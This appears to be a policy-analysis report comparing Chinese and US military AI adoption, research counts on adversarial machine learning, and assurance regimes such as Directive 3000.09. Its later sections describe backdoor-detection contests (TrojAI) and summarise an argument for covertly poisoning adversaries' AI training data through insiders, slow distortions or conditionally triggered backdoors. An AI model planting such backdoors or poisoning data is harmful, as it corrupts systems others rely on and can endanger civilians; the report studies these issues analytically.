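Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, according to Cheung and Lau, whereas CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies lead in military AI procurement as a whole. Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers built around Huawei's chips, won one of the biggest awards. Its defence contracts are all for hardware, and the buyer can run another model on the same machines if DeepSeek performs poorly. The purchase is therefore stronger evidence of confidence in the computers than in the model.

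McFaul and Bresnick give examples of requests from 2025. In August a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek for use in "psychological attack" and propaganda. In May a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to support modelling work with Qwen and "DeepSeek-70B". The second model is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further, so a unit that orders a Chinese model may still receive a partly American one.

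McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" such models, but their examples are requests. They also say in the same article that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

Evidence from 2026 has the same limit. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the report's procurement records. In October 2024 the PLA sought models from the Chinese company Zhipu for an office network, and in January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. A buyer who asks for both has not settled on either, although buyers also commonly do this to avoid depending on one supplier.

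A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment for attacking and defending computers. It called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a unit in Anhui, so the two notices may belong to one project, and counting them separately could exaggerate the demand. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees drew on classified briefings, so outsiders can't check all the evidence for their conclusions.

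PLA-linked researchers also trained Chinese systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Such papers and patents describe development and don't show which systems military units use.

### Buying and doubting at the same time

PLA authors criticised DeepSeek while PLA units were ordering it. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who report that the V3 model sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found that its response times fluctuated, its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Even institutions that favour DeepSeek want humans to retain authority, and Cheung and Lau write that its advantages must hold up under "PLA-grade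 verification".

Some of this criticism is doubtful. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy reportedly consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and the "more compact" V3 better suited to them, but DeepSeek released both models with 671 billion parameters. Either the experts meant a smaller version or someone confused the models. If the PLA confuses models when ordering software, it may test one and field another.

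Supporters propose "federated verification", watermark tracing and multifactor authentication, but these remedies don't address all of the complaints. Watermarks help trace where an output came from, and authentication controls who can log in. Neither would stop an authorised officer from receiving an overly aggressive list of targets.

### What adoption says about confidence

The army may be using DeepSeek in offices and hospitals out of caution, because people can check its work before acting on it. It may just as easily trust the model and be starting with the easiest jobs. Non-combat uses aren't always low-risk, though, since a bad treatment plan can kill a patient. The hospital reports would therefore be better evidence of the army's confidence in the model if they explained how carefully doctors had to check the plans.

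Reports that the PLA is trying its language models in hospitals are weak evidence that it trusts them, because a PLA that doubted them would probably run the same trials to learn more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst considers trust and doubt equally likely, and gives hospital trials a probability of 0.9 if the PLA trusts its models and 0.8 if it doubts them. News of the trials should then raise the analyst's estimate of trust from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the PLA instead let a model attack targets without human approval, and this had a probability of 0.3 under trust and 0.03 under doubt, the estimate would rise to about 91%. The second estimate is higher because a doubtful PLA would be far less likely than a trusting one to take that step.

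A buyer can purchase prototypes quickly and cheaply while strongly doubting that they will work. If a prototype costs 500,000 yuan and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a tool worth 10 million yuan, its expected value is 1 million yuan, twice its price.

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want AI decision aids partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. A commander who expects inexperienced officers to choose badly 40% of the time, and software 30% of the time, has a reason to prefer the software. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, the PLA could come to rely too heavily on such systems and misread military or diplomatic signals. That could happen even if nobody in the PLA thought the software was very good.

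Better evidence would come from what happens after delivery.

| Observation | More likely if the PLA trusts the system | More likely if it has doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | It passes a realistic test against an active opponent | The PLA demands changes or another test |
| Later orders | The same unit buys more and extends it to riskier work | The project ends with the prototype |
| Response to an error | Units keep using it after a limited repair | Commanders withdraw it or restrict its tasks |
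| Authority | Its choice takes effect unless an officer objects | An officer has to approve each choice |

None of these signs is conclusive. A project may end because its funding ran out, and withdrawing a faulty system could show that the PLA takes testing seriously. The authority given to a system is the strongest evidence, but war could distort it. If jamming cut the link to a drone, a commander might let it choose its own targets to avoid losing it, regardless of whether he trusted its software.

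Outsiders will rarely see acceptance results or military orders about an AI system's authority. Later purchases are easier to follow, because notices and contract awards can identify the product and sometimes the unit. Researchers could check whether the three-to-six-month projects of 2023 and 2024 led to follow-up purchases in 2025 and 2026. A larger purchase by a unit that had already tried the prototype would be better evidence of confidence than another first request for DeepSeek.

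## Counting military-linked research on AI robustness

The procurement notices show what PLA units want, and scientific papers show what PLA researchers work on. The laboratory papers described earlier are examples, so they can't show how common such work is. A count of papers could show whether military laboratories publish more on robustness than they used to, what share of Chinese robustness research they produce, and which civilian universities help them.

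CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, publish counts of Chinese research in this field, but neither separates authors who work for the PLA from other Chinese authors.

### How to build a count

A researcher first has to choose a database. Web of Science covers mostly English-language journals and conferences that its editors select, while CNKI covers Chinese journals.

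The next step is to define the subject through search terms. A search for "adversarial example" returns few irrelevant papers, but it misses those that use only terms such as "physical attack" or "camouflage". A search for "adversarial" alone also returns papers on generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two networks against each other. These papers are usually unrelated to robustness.

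Citation clusters can catch some of the papers that a keyword search misses. Papers on the same subject tend to cite each other, so software can group them even if they use different words. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) began with keywords and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used those keywords and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and narrowed the list to 13. They then checked a random sample of abstracts from those and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

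Three of the eight clusters, with 6,154 papers in total, deal with robustness. The largest, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about creating adversarial examples and defending against them. But clusters are hard to reproduce, because they change as new papers cite old ones. CSET updated its map in August 2021, and the clusters that Toner and Acharya describe no longer existed in that form when their study came out.

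Finally, the researcher has to label the authors' institutions and divide the credit for joint papers. Suppose four authors work at NUDT and one at a British university. ETO would count one paper for China and one for Britain. ASPI would give China 0.8 of a paper and Britain 0.2. ETO's method is better for showing who works with whom, but it exaggerates the contribution of minor partners.

### What the published counts show

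The table gives each country's share of the world's papers. "Most cited" means the tenth of papers with the most citations.

| Count | Years | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, adversarial machine learning, all papers | 2019–2024 | 27 | 18 |
| ETO, adversarial machine learning, most cited | 2019–2024 | 32 | 26 |
| ETO, AI safety, all papers | 2019–2024 | 12 | 21 |
| ETO, AI safety, most cited | 2019–2024 | 16 | 30 |
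| ASPI, adversarial AI, most cited | 2018–2022 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| ASPI, adversarial AI, most cited | 2019–2023 | 31.1 | 19.5 |

China produces more articles than the United States on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, but fewer on AI safety. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* counts 8,984 articles with authors in China and 6,064 with authors in the United States. ETO's *AI safety* counts 6,772 for China and 11,829 for the United States.

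ETO defines AI safety very broadly, but at least 24% of China's articles on adversarial machine learning fall outside the category, because China has 2,212 more articles in adversarial machine learning than in AI safety. Whether China appears to neglect safety can therefore depend on which count is cited.

ETO's counts have also changed a lot between editions. In *The state of global AI safety research*, from April 2024, 58% of the most-cited AI safety papers had American authors. The figure was 44% in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, and is now 30%. American research can't have declined that fast, because each edition covers mostly the same years as the one before. ETO uses a machine-learning model to select the papers and calls its numbers estimates, so changes to the model or the database probably explain much of the drop. China's share changed much less, from 20%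 to 18% to 16%.

China's research output in adversarial machine learning rose by 105% between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9%. But Chinese research has grown in almost every field. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, puts China's share of global research output at nearly 40%, up from 13% in 2005. The rise in adversarial work may reflect that general growth more than a special interest in deceiving AI.

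About 14% of American articles on adversarial machine learning are among the most cited tenth, compared with 12% of Chinese ones.

ASPI's category may be narrower than its name suggests. *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) called it "Adversarial AI – reverse engineering", which a Reuters report in the International Business Times explained as uncovering the data used to build a model. A study of camouflage would not fit that definition. Outsiders can't check what the category includes, because ASPI keeps its search terms secret to stop countries and institutions from manipulating the results. ASPI also improved those terms between the two editions, which may explain part of China's growing lead.

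In ASPI's 2023 edition, Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, had a combined share of 33.7%, more than China's. Since then, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* has reported that China leads in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025, but it gives no separate figure for adversarial AI. It stresses that the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current technical level.

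Toner and Acharya found a different ranking in older data, with American papers on robustness still clearly outnumbering Chinese ones up to 2020. China was further behind in interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. This is odd because explainability was the most common complaint about AI among the experts in Bresnick's survey. Chinese researchers may have found robustness easier to study, or the experts may have complained about explainability because so few people were working on it.

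### Where the PLA would appear

No PLA institution is among the ten organisations with the most articles in ETO's count of adversarial machine learning research. Wuhan University is tenth with 204 articles. If ETO has grouped all of NUDT's papers under one name, NUDT has at most 204, or about 2% of the Chinese total. Several PLA institutions together could still have a larger share.

ASPI's data include individual PLA institutions. In the 2023 edition, ASPI named NUDT the world's leading institution in electronic warfare and advanced aircraft engines. But ASPI ranks institutions individually and doesn't calculate a total for the PLA.

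Such rankings also depend on what counts as one institution. In 2023 the University of California system ranked first in adversarial AI. ASPI counted it as a single institution then, but has since split it into its separate universities. Anyone counting PLA research would also have to decide whether to count the AMS's many institutes together or separately.

### Four papers under three rules

The number of papers that count as military-linked depends heavily on the definition, as three examples show. The 2022 scattering-model study by Peng and colleagues has five authors, all at NUDT. The full-coverage camouflage study by Wang and colleagues has a first author at Zhejiang University and seven co-authors at the AMS. The image-warping study by Zhang and colleagues comes entirely from Fudan University.

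The fourth is *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*, by Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025). They work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the "Seven Sons", and at Kyung Hee University in South Korea. ASPI calls the Beijing institute a leading university for defence research.

| Paper | Any PLA author | First author in the PLA | Any university with defence ties |
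|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (NUDT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (Zhejiang, AMS) | Yes | No | If the list includes Zhejiang |
| Zheng and colleagues (Beijing Institute of Technology) | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (Fudan) | No | No | If the list includes Fudan |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** | **2 to 4** |

Depending on the counting rule, the military share of the same four papers can range from a quarter to all of them. Two rules can also give the same total but select different papers. With a short list of universities, the defence-ties rule counts two papers, as the PLA-author rule does, but it includes the paper from the Beijing Institute of Technology. It excludes the paper with seven AMS authors because it covers only universities and the AMS is a research academy.

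The first-author rule is misleading for Wang and colleagues' paper. The second author, who contributed equally, and the corresponding author both work at the AMS. ASPI's method of dividing credit would give the AMS seven-eighths of the paper.

The "any PLA author" rule is the best of the three for counting research by the armed forces, because every paper it counts involved at least one person in the PLA. The defence-ties rule is more useful for estimating how much expertise the PLA could draw on. It is a poor measure of what the PLA is doing, because a large university with one defence laboratory also employs hundreds of people who have never worked with that laboratory.

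Lists of universities with defence ties also change. ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker covered 100 civilian universities before August 2025, when ASPI added the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ten of its institutes, according to the University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025). The academy has 545 articles on adversarial machine learning in ETO's count, more than any other organisation. A researcher who treated every institution in the tracker as military-linked would have added up to 545 existing articles to the total that month. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) also mentions updated risk ratings, so counting only the highest-risk universities would not have kept the list stable.

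### Names that hide a military link

Some institutes with military connections publish under names that sound civilian. A possible example is the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, whose researchers wrapped the Peugeot in camouflage. Some reports suggest that it is part of the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering, which would make all five authors of that study military rather than civilian. Adding the institute to the list would change how every paper it has published is counted.

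Leaving out doubtful names makes the military share too low, while including them risks labelling civilians as soldiers. A researcher can report totals with and without these names to show how much they affect the count.

Other institutions have both civilian and defence links. According to ASPI, Xidian University belongs to the Ministry of Education, but the government's defence industry agency and China Electronics Technology Group also help supervise it. Xidian ranks seventh in ETO's count of adversarial machine learning articles, with 227.

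Email addresses do not reliably reveal hidden military links. Of the seven AMS authors in the camouflage study, three gave NUDT addresses, one gave a Peking University address and three used private accounts. Anyone searching for NUDT addresses would find the paper but credit the wrong institution. In the scattering-model study, two of the five NUDT authors also used private accounts.

ASPI has a better tool, a dictionary of more than 2,000 institutions that records aliases, mergers and name changes. ASPI uses it to attribute papers from Pratt & Whitney and Raytheon to their current parent company, RTX. The same approach would work for PLA institutions, but only once somebody has established which names belong to them.

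### What the databases leave out

ASPI's data excludes classified research. If a PLA laboratory found a camouflage pattern that reliably worked against foreign drones, it would probably stop publishing on the subject, and the count would fall while the PLA's ability improved.

Chinese-language work is also largely missing. Only 0.76% of the 6.8 million papers in ASPI's 2024 dataset are in Chinese, and the share falls to 0.02% among the highly cited papers on which ASPI bases most of its rankings. ETO leaves out articles published solely in Chinese, so most of the 59 articles in Bresnick's survey would be absent from its data, although many of their authors work for the PLA. The older data behind Toner and Acharya's study did include CNKI, according to CSET.

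Omitting papers that aren't in English could distort the military share as well as the total. In a hypothetical example, civilians write 900 papers and PLA researchers write 100, and 80% of the civilian papers but only 40% of the PLA papers are in English. An English-language database would then contain 720 civilian papers and 40 PLA papers, so the PLA's share would appear to be about 5% instead of 10%.

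### Why a ratio of attacks to defences says little about intent

Comparing the number of papers on attacking AI with the number on defending it could mislead readers. If PLA researchers published three attacks for every defence, a reader might conclude that they care more about deceiving an enemy's AI than about securing their own.

The four papers show how much such a ratio depends on the way mixed studies are counted. Three propose only an attack, while the NUDT study proposes an attack and tests a defence. Counting the NUDT study on both sides gives four attacks to one defence. Splitting it equally gives 3.5 to 0.5, or seven to one. Excluding it leaves three attacks and no defences, so no ratio can be calculated.

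Academic incentives also favour attacks. A new attack only has to succeed against existing models on a public dataset, whereas a defence can fail as soon as someone finds a better attack. Zheng and colleagues could present their attack as the first of its kind against radar models, which helps get a paper published whether or not the researchers have a military purpose. Both papers in the table without a PLA author propose only attacks. A high ratio among PLA authors would therefore be informative only if it were clearly higher than among civilians working on the same problems.

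The labels also describe a technique, not its purpose. Zheng and colleagues present their attack as a way to evaluate how robust radar recognisers are. Gao, Li and colleagues at Beihang University say in *General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints* that their attack can protect images of targets from recognition by adversaries. Both are attacks on a model, but evaluating robustness would help an army improve its own software, while protecting images would help it hide from an adversary's software.

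Secrecy could raise or lower the ratio, since the PLA has reason to hide both its best attacks and the defences in its own weapons, and outsiders don't know which it hides more often.

Even a published defence may never have been used to fix a weapon. Engineers would still have to apply the extra training from the scattering-model study, for example, to software in service and test the result. A more useful count would record, for each published weakness, whether the same institution later published a defence or whether the attack became part of a test that suppliers had to pass. Compiling it would require reading each paper and test standard, and the standards may be secret.

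## Chinese and US approaches to military AI assurance

A published defence against adversarial examples helps soldiers only if someone tests the software they receive and can refuse to field it. Assurance is the body of evidence that a system will work as intended, such as test results, design records and user reports. The United States is a useful comparison because it publishes many of its rules and official accounts of how well the military follows them. Outsiders studying the PLA rely mostly on summaries of regulations, journal articles and procurement notices. The PLA may have detailed secret rules for AI, and American officials may neglect the rules they publish.

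### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

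US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require a person to approve every shot, so they could exercise that judgment by deciding beforehand where to release a weapon and against what. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

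Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary must then approve it before units receive it. The table applies these rules to hypothetical cases.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
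| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, not people |
| A drone that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | No | It uses no lethal or physical force |
| A loitering munition that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes, twice | No exemption applies |
| The same munition, altered for use in cities | Yes, twice more | The earlier approval did not cover cities |

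Software updates are harder to classify. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Retraining a recogniser to spot one new decoy may change weights throughout the network, but the department could still call it a minor update.

Tests of an American weapon must give enough confidence that it will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", whether or not the weapon needs senior review. Wang Zhi of the PLA's Unit 91776 defined an operational test in similar terms. The American weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. The US military services must make any AI in the weapon resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing.

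The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not reach software that recommends targets to a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the military should treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. The change would matter because a wrong recommendation can kill the wrong people even if an officer fires the weapon. The PLA buys a lot of software for intelligence and command, so a Chinese rule limited to weapons would leave the same gap.

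The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, the legal website Just Security described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have changed its practice without announcing it, since the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

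### From ethical principles to "AI first"

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Most have counterparts in the Tsinghua glossary described earlier. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which the glossary calls controllability. "Traceable" means the people who work with a system understand it and can audit its data and design.

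The department then turned the principles into a programme called Responsible AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, on matters such as oversight and testing, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, runs the programme and, under Directive 3000.09, issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons.

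In January 2026, a new US military AI strategy called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. It redefined Responsible AI to include using models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses. The 2020 principles had defined responsibility as military personnel exercising judgment and care. The new wording mainly concerns suppliers' restrictions on use and does not address whether a model works.

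NSPM-11 followed in June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The privacy campaign group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. But the memorandum still requires testing. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the conditions a system was designed for.

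Explainability was the most common concern about trust among the Chinese experts in Bresnick's survey, but it is not one of those four qualities. The 2023 directive does require relevant personnel to be able to explain a weapon's technology and data sources.

The memorandum also shows that the White House, like the PLA, worries about being cut off by American suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

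### Who tests the weapons

The American services carry out most operational tests through their own test organisations. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above them. Congress created it in 1983 so that somebody outside the programmes would judge the results. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the tests were realistic.

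In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and to stop using contractors. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. But an independent check duplicates some work on purpose, because a second team may notice what the first had reasons to overlook. The office kept its duties under the directive but had far fewer people to perform them.

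Plans for drones could also weaken the independence of testing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command with its own authority over operational tests. It also describes an existing task force responsible for testing, training with and deploying drones. An organisation that both tests and deploys drones has a good reason to reject a bad one, since its own troops would have to use it. But it would also have to meet its own deadlines, and a failed test would cause delays.

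In China, the conflict of interest also involves the developers, because they help run the tests on which the PLA bases its decision. Neither country's arrangement necessarily produces bad tests. Outsiders can find out how many people the American office employs, but the number and independence of the PLA's AI testers are unknown.

Some critics also want testing to be faster. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies, partly so that troops would get weapons sooner. Better tests can also save time, as Chinese specialists argued when they called for battlefield conditions in early tests.

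### GARD and TrojAI

American research agencies have run large programmes on two of the weaknesses that Chinese researchers study. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to find defences that work against many kinds of adversarial examples, because engineers can't predict which kind an enemy will use. NUDT's radar experiments show why such defences are difficult to build, since hardening a network against reflectors did not protect it against pixel changes. GARD's teams also built Armory, a public platform for testing different defences against the same attacks.

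TrojAI, a project of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, focuses on detecting backdoors in AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, gives research teams' detection programs a set of trained models, some of which contain a backdoor with a hidden trigger. Each program has to estimate the probability that a model has a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. A separate organisation therefore evaluates the teams' work, whereas in the Chinese laboratory studies described earlier, the researchers generally chose the attack, the defence and the test themselves. A Chinese agency may run similar contests that it doesn't publicise.

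A good score in such a contest can be misleading when backdoors are rare in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 test models have backdoors, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. If an army instead checks 100,000 models of which 100 have backdoors, it gets 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2% of those 5,085 alarms are correct, and somebody still has to investigate them all.

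Neither American programme shows that American weapons are well protected. A defence developed on a research platform still has to be written into a contract and then tested, and those steps are mostly hidden from outsiders in both countries. China publishes more papers than the United States on adversarial machine learning. The American programmes are better evidence of organisation, because a government agency set shared problems and paid for shared tests.

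Record-keeping could help with backdoors that no detector finds. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require developers to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If somebody later finds a backdoor in a particular model, the Pentagon would know which programs to check. This depends on developers keeping honest records, as Chinese rules on traceable data would.

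### An American case for poisoning enemy AI

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (June 2025) argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the military AI training data of adversaries such as China and Russia, for example so that their drones misidentify American vehicles. Chinese authors fear that foreign suppliers might do the same to China. The article is by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, and was published by the Lieber Institute, a law of war institute at West Point, which does not endorse his views.

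Conti considers delivering the data through a cyber operation or through a person with access to a foreign laboratory, contractor or dataset. He thinks an engineer secretly working for the United States would have the best chance of success but would also be the riskiest choice. The attackers could avoid detection by adding small distortions over a long period or by planting a backdoor that works only under certain conditions.

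Conti bases his legal argument on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers secret operations intended to influence conditions abroad. These operations require a formal presidential decision and notice to Congress. Conti would allow poisoning in peacetime, before an enemy fields the system. The law of armed conflict would not strictly apply then, but he wants planners to follow its principles by targeting military systems and making triggers work only in narrowly defined military situations.

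Such precision would be difficult to achieve. An attacker who relabels pictures of American tanks as lorries wants the enemy's recogniser to ignore the tanks. The same false labels could also make it confuse lorries with tanks, so that it sometimes attacks a lorry. The enemy may also retrain the recogniser with other data, and the attacker can't test the result. Conti acknowledges that a poisoned system could cause civilian harm and that the enemy could blame the United States. He still thinks protecting American troops justifies the method.

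He also expects retaliation, and says the United States is particularly vulnerable because it uses open, commercial and foreign data. He writes as if the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had closed in 2022, still existed. His article is better evidence of what an American officer can propose in public than of what the military is doing.

The *PLA Daily* article on attacking data, algorithms and computing power deserves the same caution. Conti is more specific about method and law than the article is, and proposes acting before a war.

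### What outside scrutiny has found

GAO's October 2026 report shows that American practice can fall short of policy. The auditors surveyed ten AI projects, including software that recognises targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of them said the requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage.

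The department had reported 378 uses of AI, so ten projects give only a rough idea of the whole. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not binding in the way a department instruction is. The four projects had therefore not necessarily broken a rule.

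Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April. A council for solving common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities and said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

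Oversight doesn't guarantee that the US Department of Defense (DoD) will fix the problems identified. GAO had earlier asked the department for a timeline for defining its AI workforce, but by September 2025 GAO had received no new information since an August 2024 plan. The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) can verify some reforms directly. In an evaluation of how the AI office governs and buys AI, it lists one recommendation as closed, meaning that inspectors had verified the correction, and another as agreed but unfinished.

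The most important decisions remain secret. When a reporter asked about weapon reviews under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular system, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The public therefore can't tell how often senior officials reject a weapon. Officials can also waive the directive's requirements. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, deals with notifying others of such waivers, which would help Congress more than the public.

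The PLA has auditors and discipline inspectors too, but they answer to the Central Military Commission. If they have surveyed AI projects as GAO did, the results are not public.

### Pressure to field quickly

The Pentagon's most urgent project in late 2026 is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is supposed to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists concern guidance, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander. None concerns testing, but a one-page memo is unlikely to include a test plan.

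Two days before the announcement, Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals before all the paperwork is complete. The services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

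There is a good argument for counting delay as a risk. Suppose a base has a 2% chance of a damaging drone attack each month. Holding back a new defence for five more months of tests would leave the base with about a 9.6% chance of at least one such attack (1 − 0.98⁵). A commander should compare that with the chance that the defence shoots down a friendly helicopter, but he needs the tests to make a reasonable estimate of that chance.

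Chinese officers face similar pressure to field AI quickly. Many AI projects in the procurement notices had deadlines of three to six months, and in April 2026 *PLA Daily* urged faster adoption after the war with Iran. Each country also uses the other as a reason to hurry. NSPM-11 says that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples. In 2020, a PLA contributor warned that fear of falling behind would lead countries to field unreliable AI.

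### Motive, openness or institutions

Official documents offer the best evidence that the two militaries differ in motive. Directive 3000.09 exists partly to prevent "unintended engagements", and NSPM-11 mentions minimising harm to civilians. Xinhua's summary of the PLA's 2022 test regulation emphasises combat and mentions neither accidents nor civilians. However, this compares complete American documents with a news summary of a Chinese one. The United States also promotes trustworthy AI for military reasons. GAO describes faster adoption as a goal of Responsible AI, and Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI". A Chinese engineer who makes an air-combat program explainable so that pilots will use it has much the same aim.

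Alternatively, the two militaries may behave alike but differ in how much they disclose. If each had ten AI projects and four of them ignored official guidance, GAO would report the American four, but nobody outside China would hear about the Chinese four. The public record would then show the same pattern it does now, even though conduct was the same on both sides. But openness can also change conduct, because officials who expect an audit have a reason to prepare for it. China is also open about some research. NUDT released its attack code and radar dataset, while the Pentagon keeps its weapon reviews secret.

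The institutional difference is easier to establish. Congress can create a test office by law, control its budget and send auditors into the department. In China, the same commission commands the forces, controls the organisation that buys their weapons and receives the inspectors' reports. A PLA tester who finds a serious fault therefore has nobody outside that hierarchy to report it to. Hegseth's cuts to the US test office show that its independence is fragile, but also that having more than one check is useful, since GAO could still examine the department's AI work afterwards.

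Institutional differences best explain the public evidence and much of the difference in openness. GAO, for example, publishes its findings because it works for Congress. The case for a lasting difference in motive is weaker, because American policy moved sharply towards speed within 18 months of a change of government, even though the text of Directive 3000.09 did not change. This evidence does not show that American weapons are better tested, since GAO's findings concern management more than failure rates, and no comparable failure rates are public for either side.

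### Talks on how to test

Some American specialists have proposed discussing military AI testing with China. In 2021, Michael Horowitz, who later directed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, and Paul Scharre listed testing and evaluation among possible measures to build confidence between militaries. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement produced common test standards for military AI.

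In 2026, US policy on foreign military AI relied mainly on allies. NSPM-11 directs the secretary of state to work with allies and partners on threats from foreign AI, but it does not call for discussing test methods with China. It also orders officials to prepare standard methods for testing AI in national security by early October and to publish them "where appropriate". If published, these methods would at least give the two countries a text to discuss.

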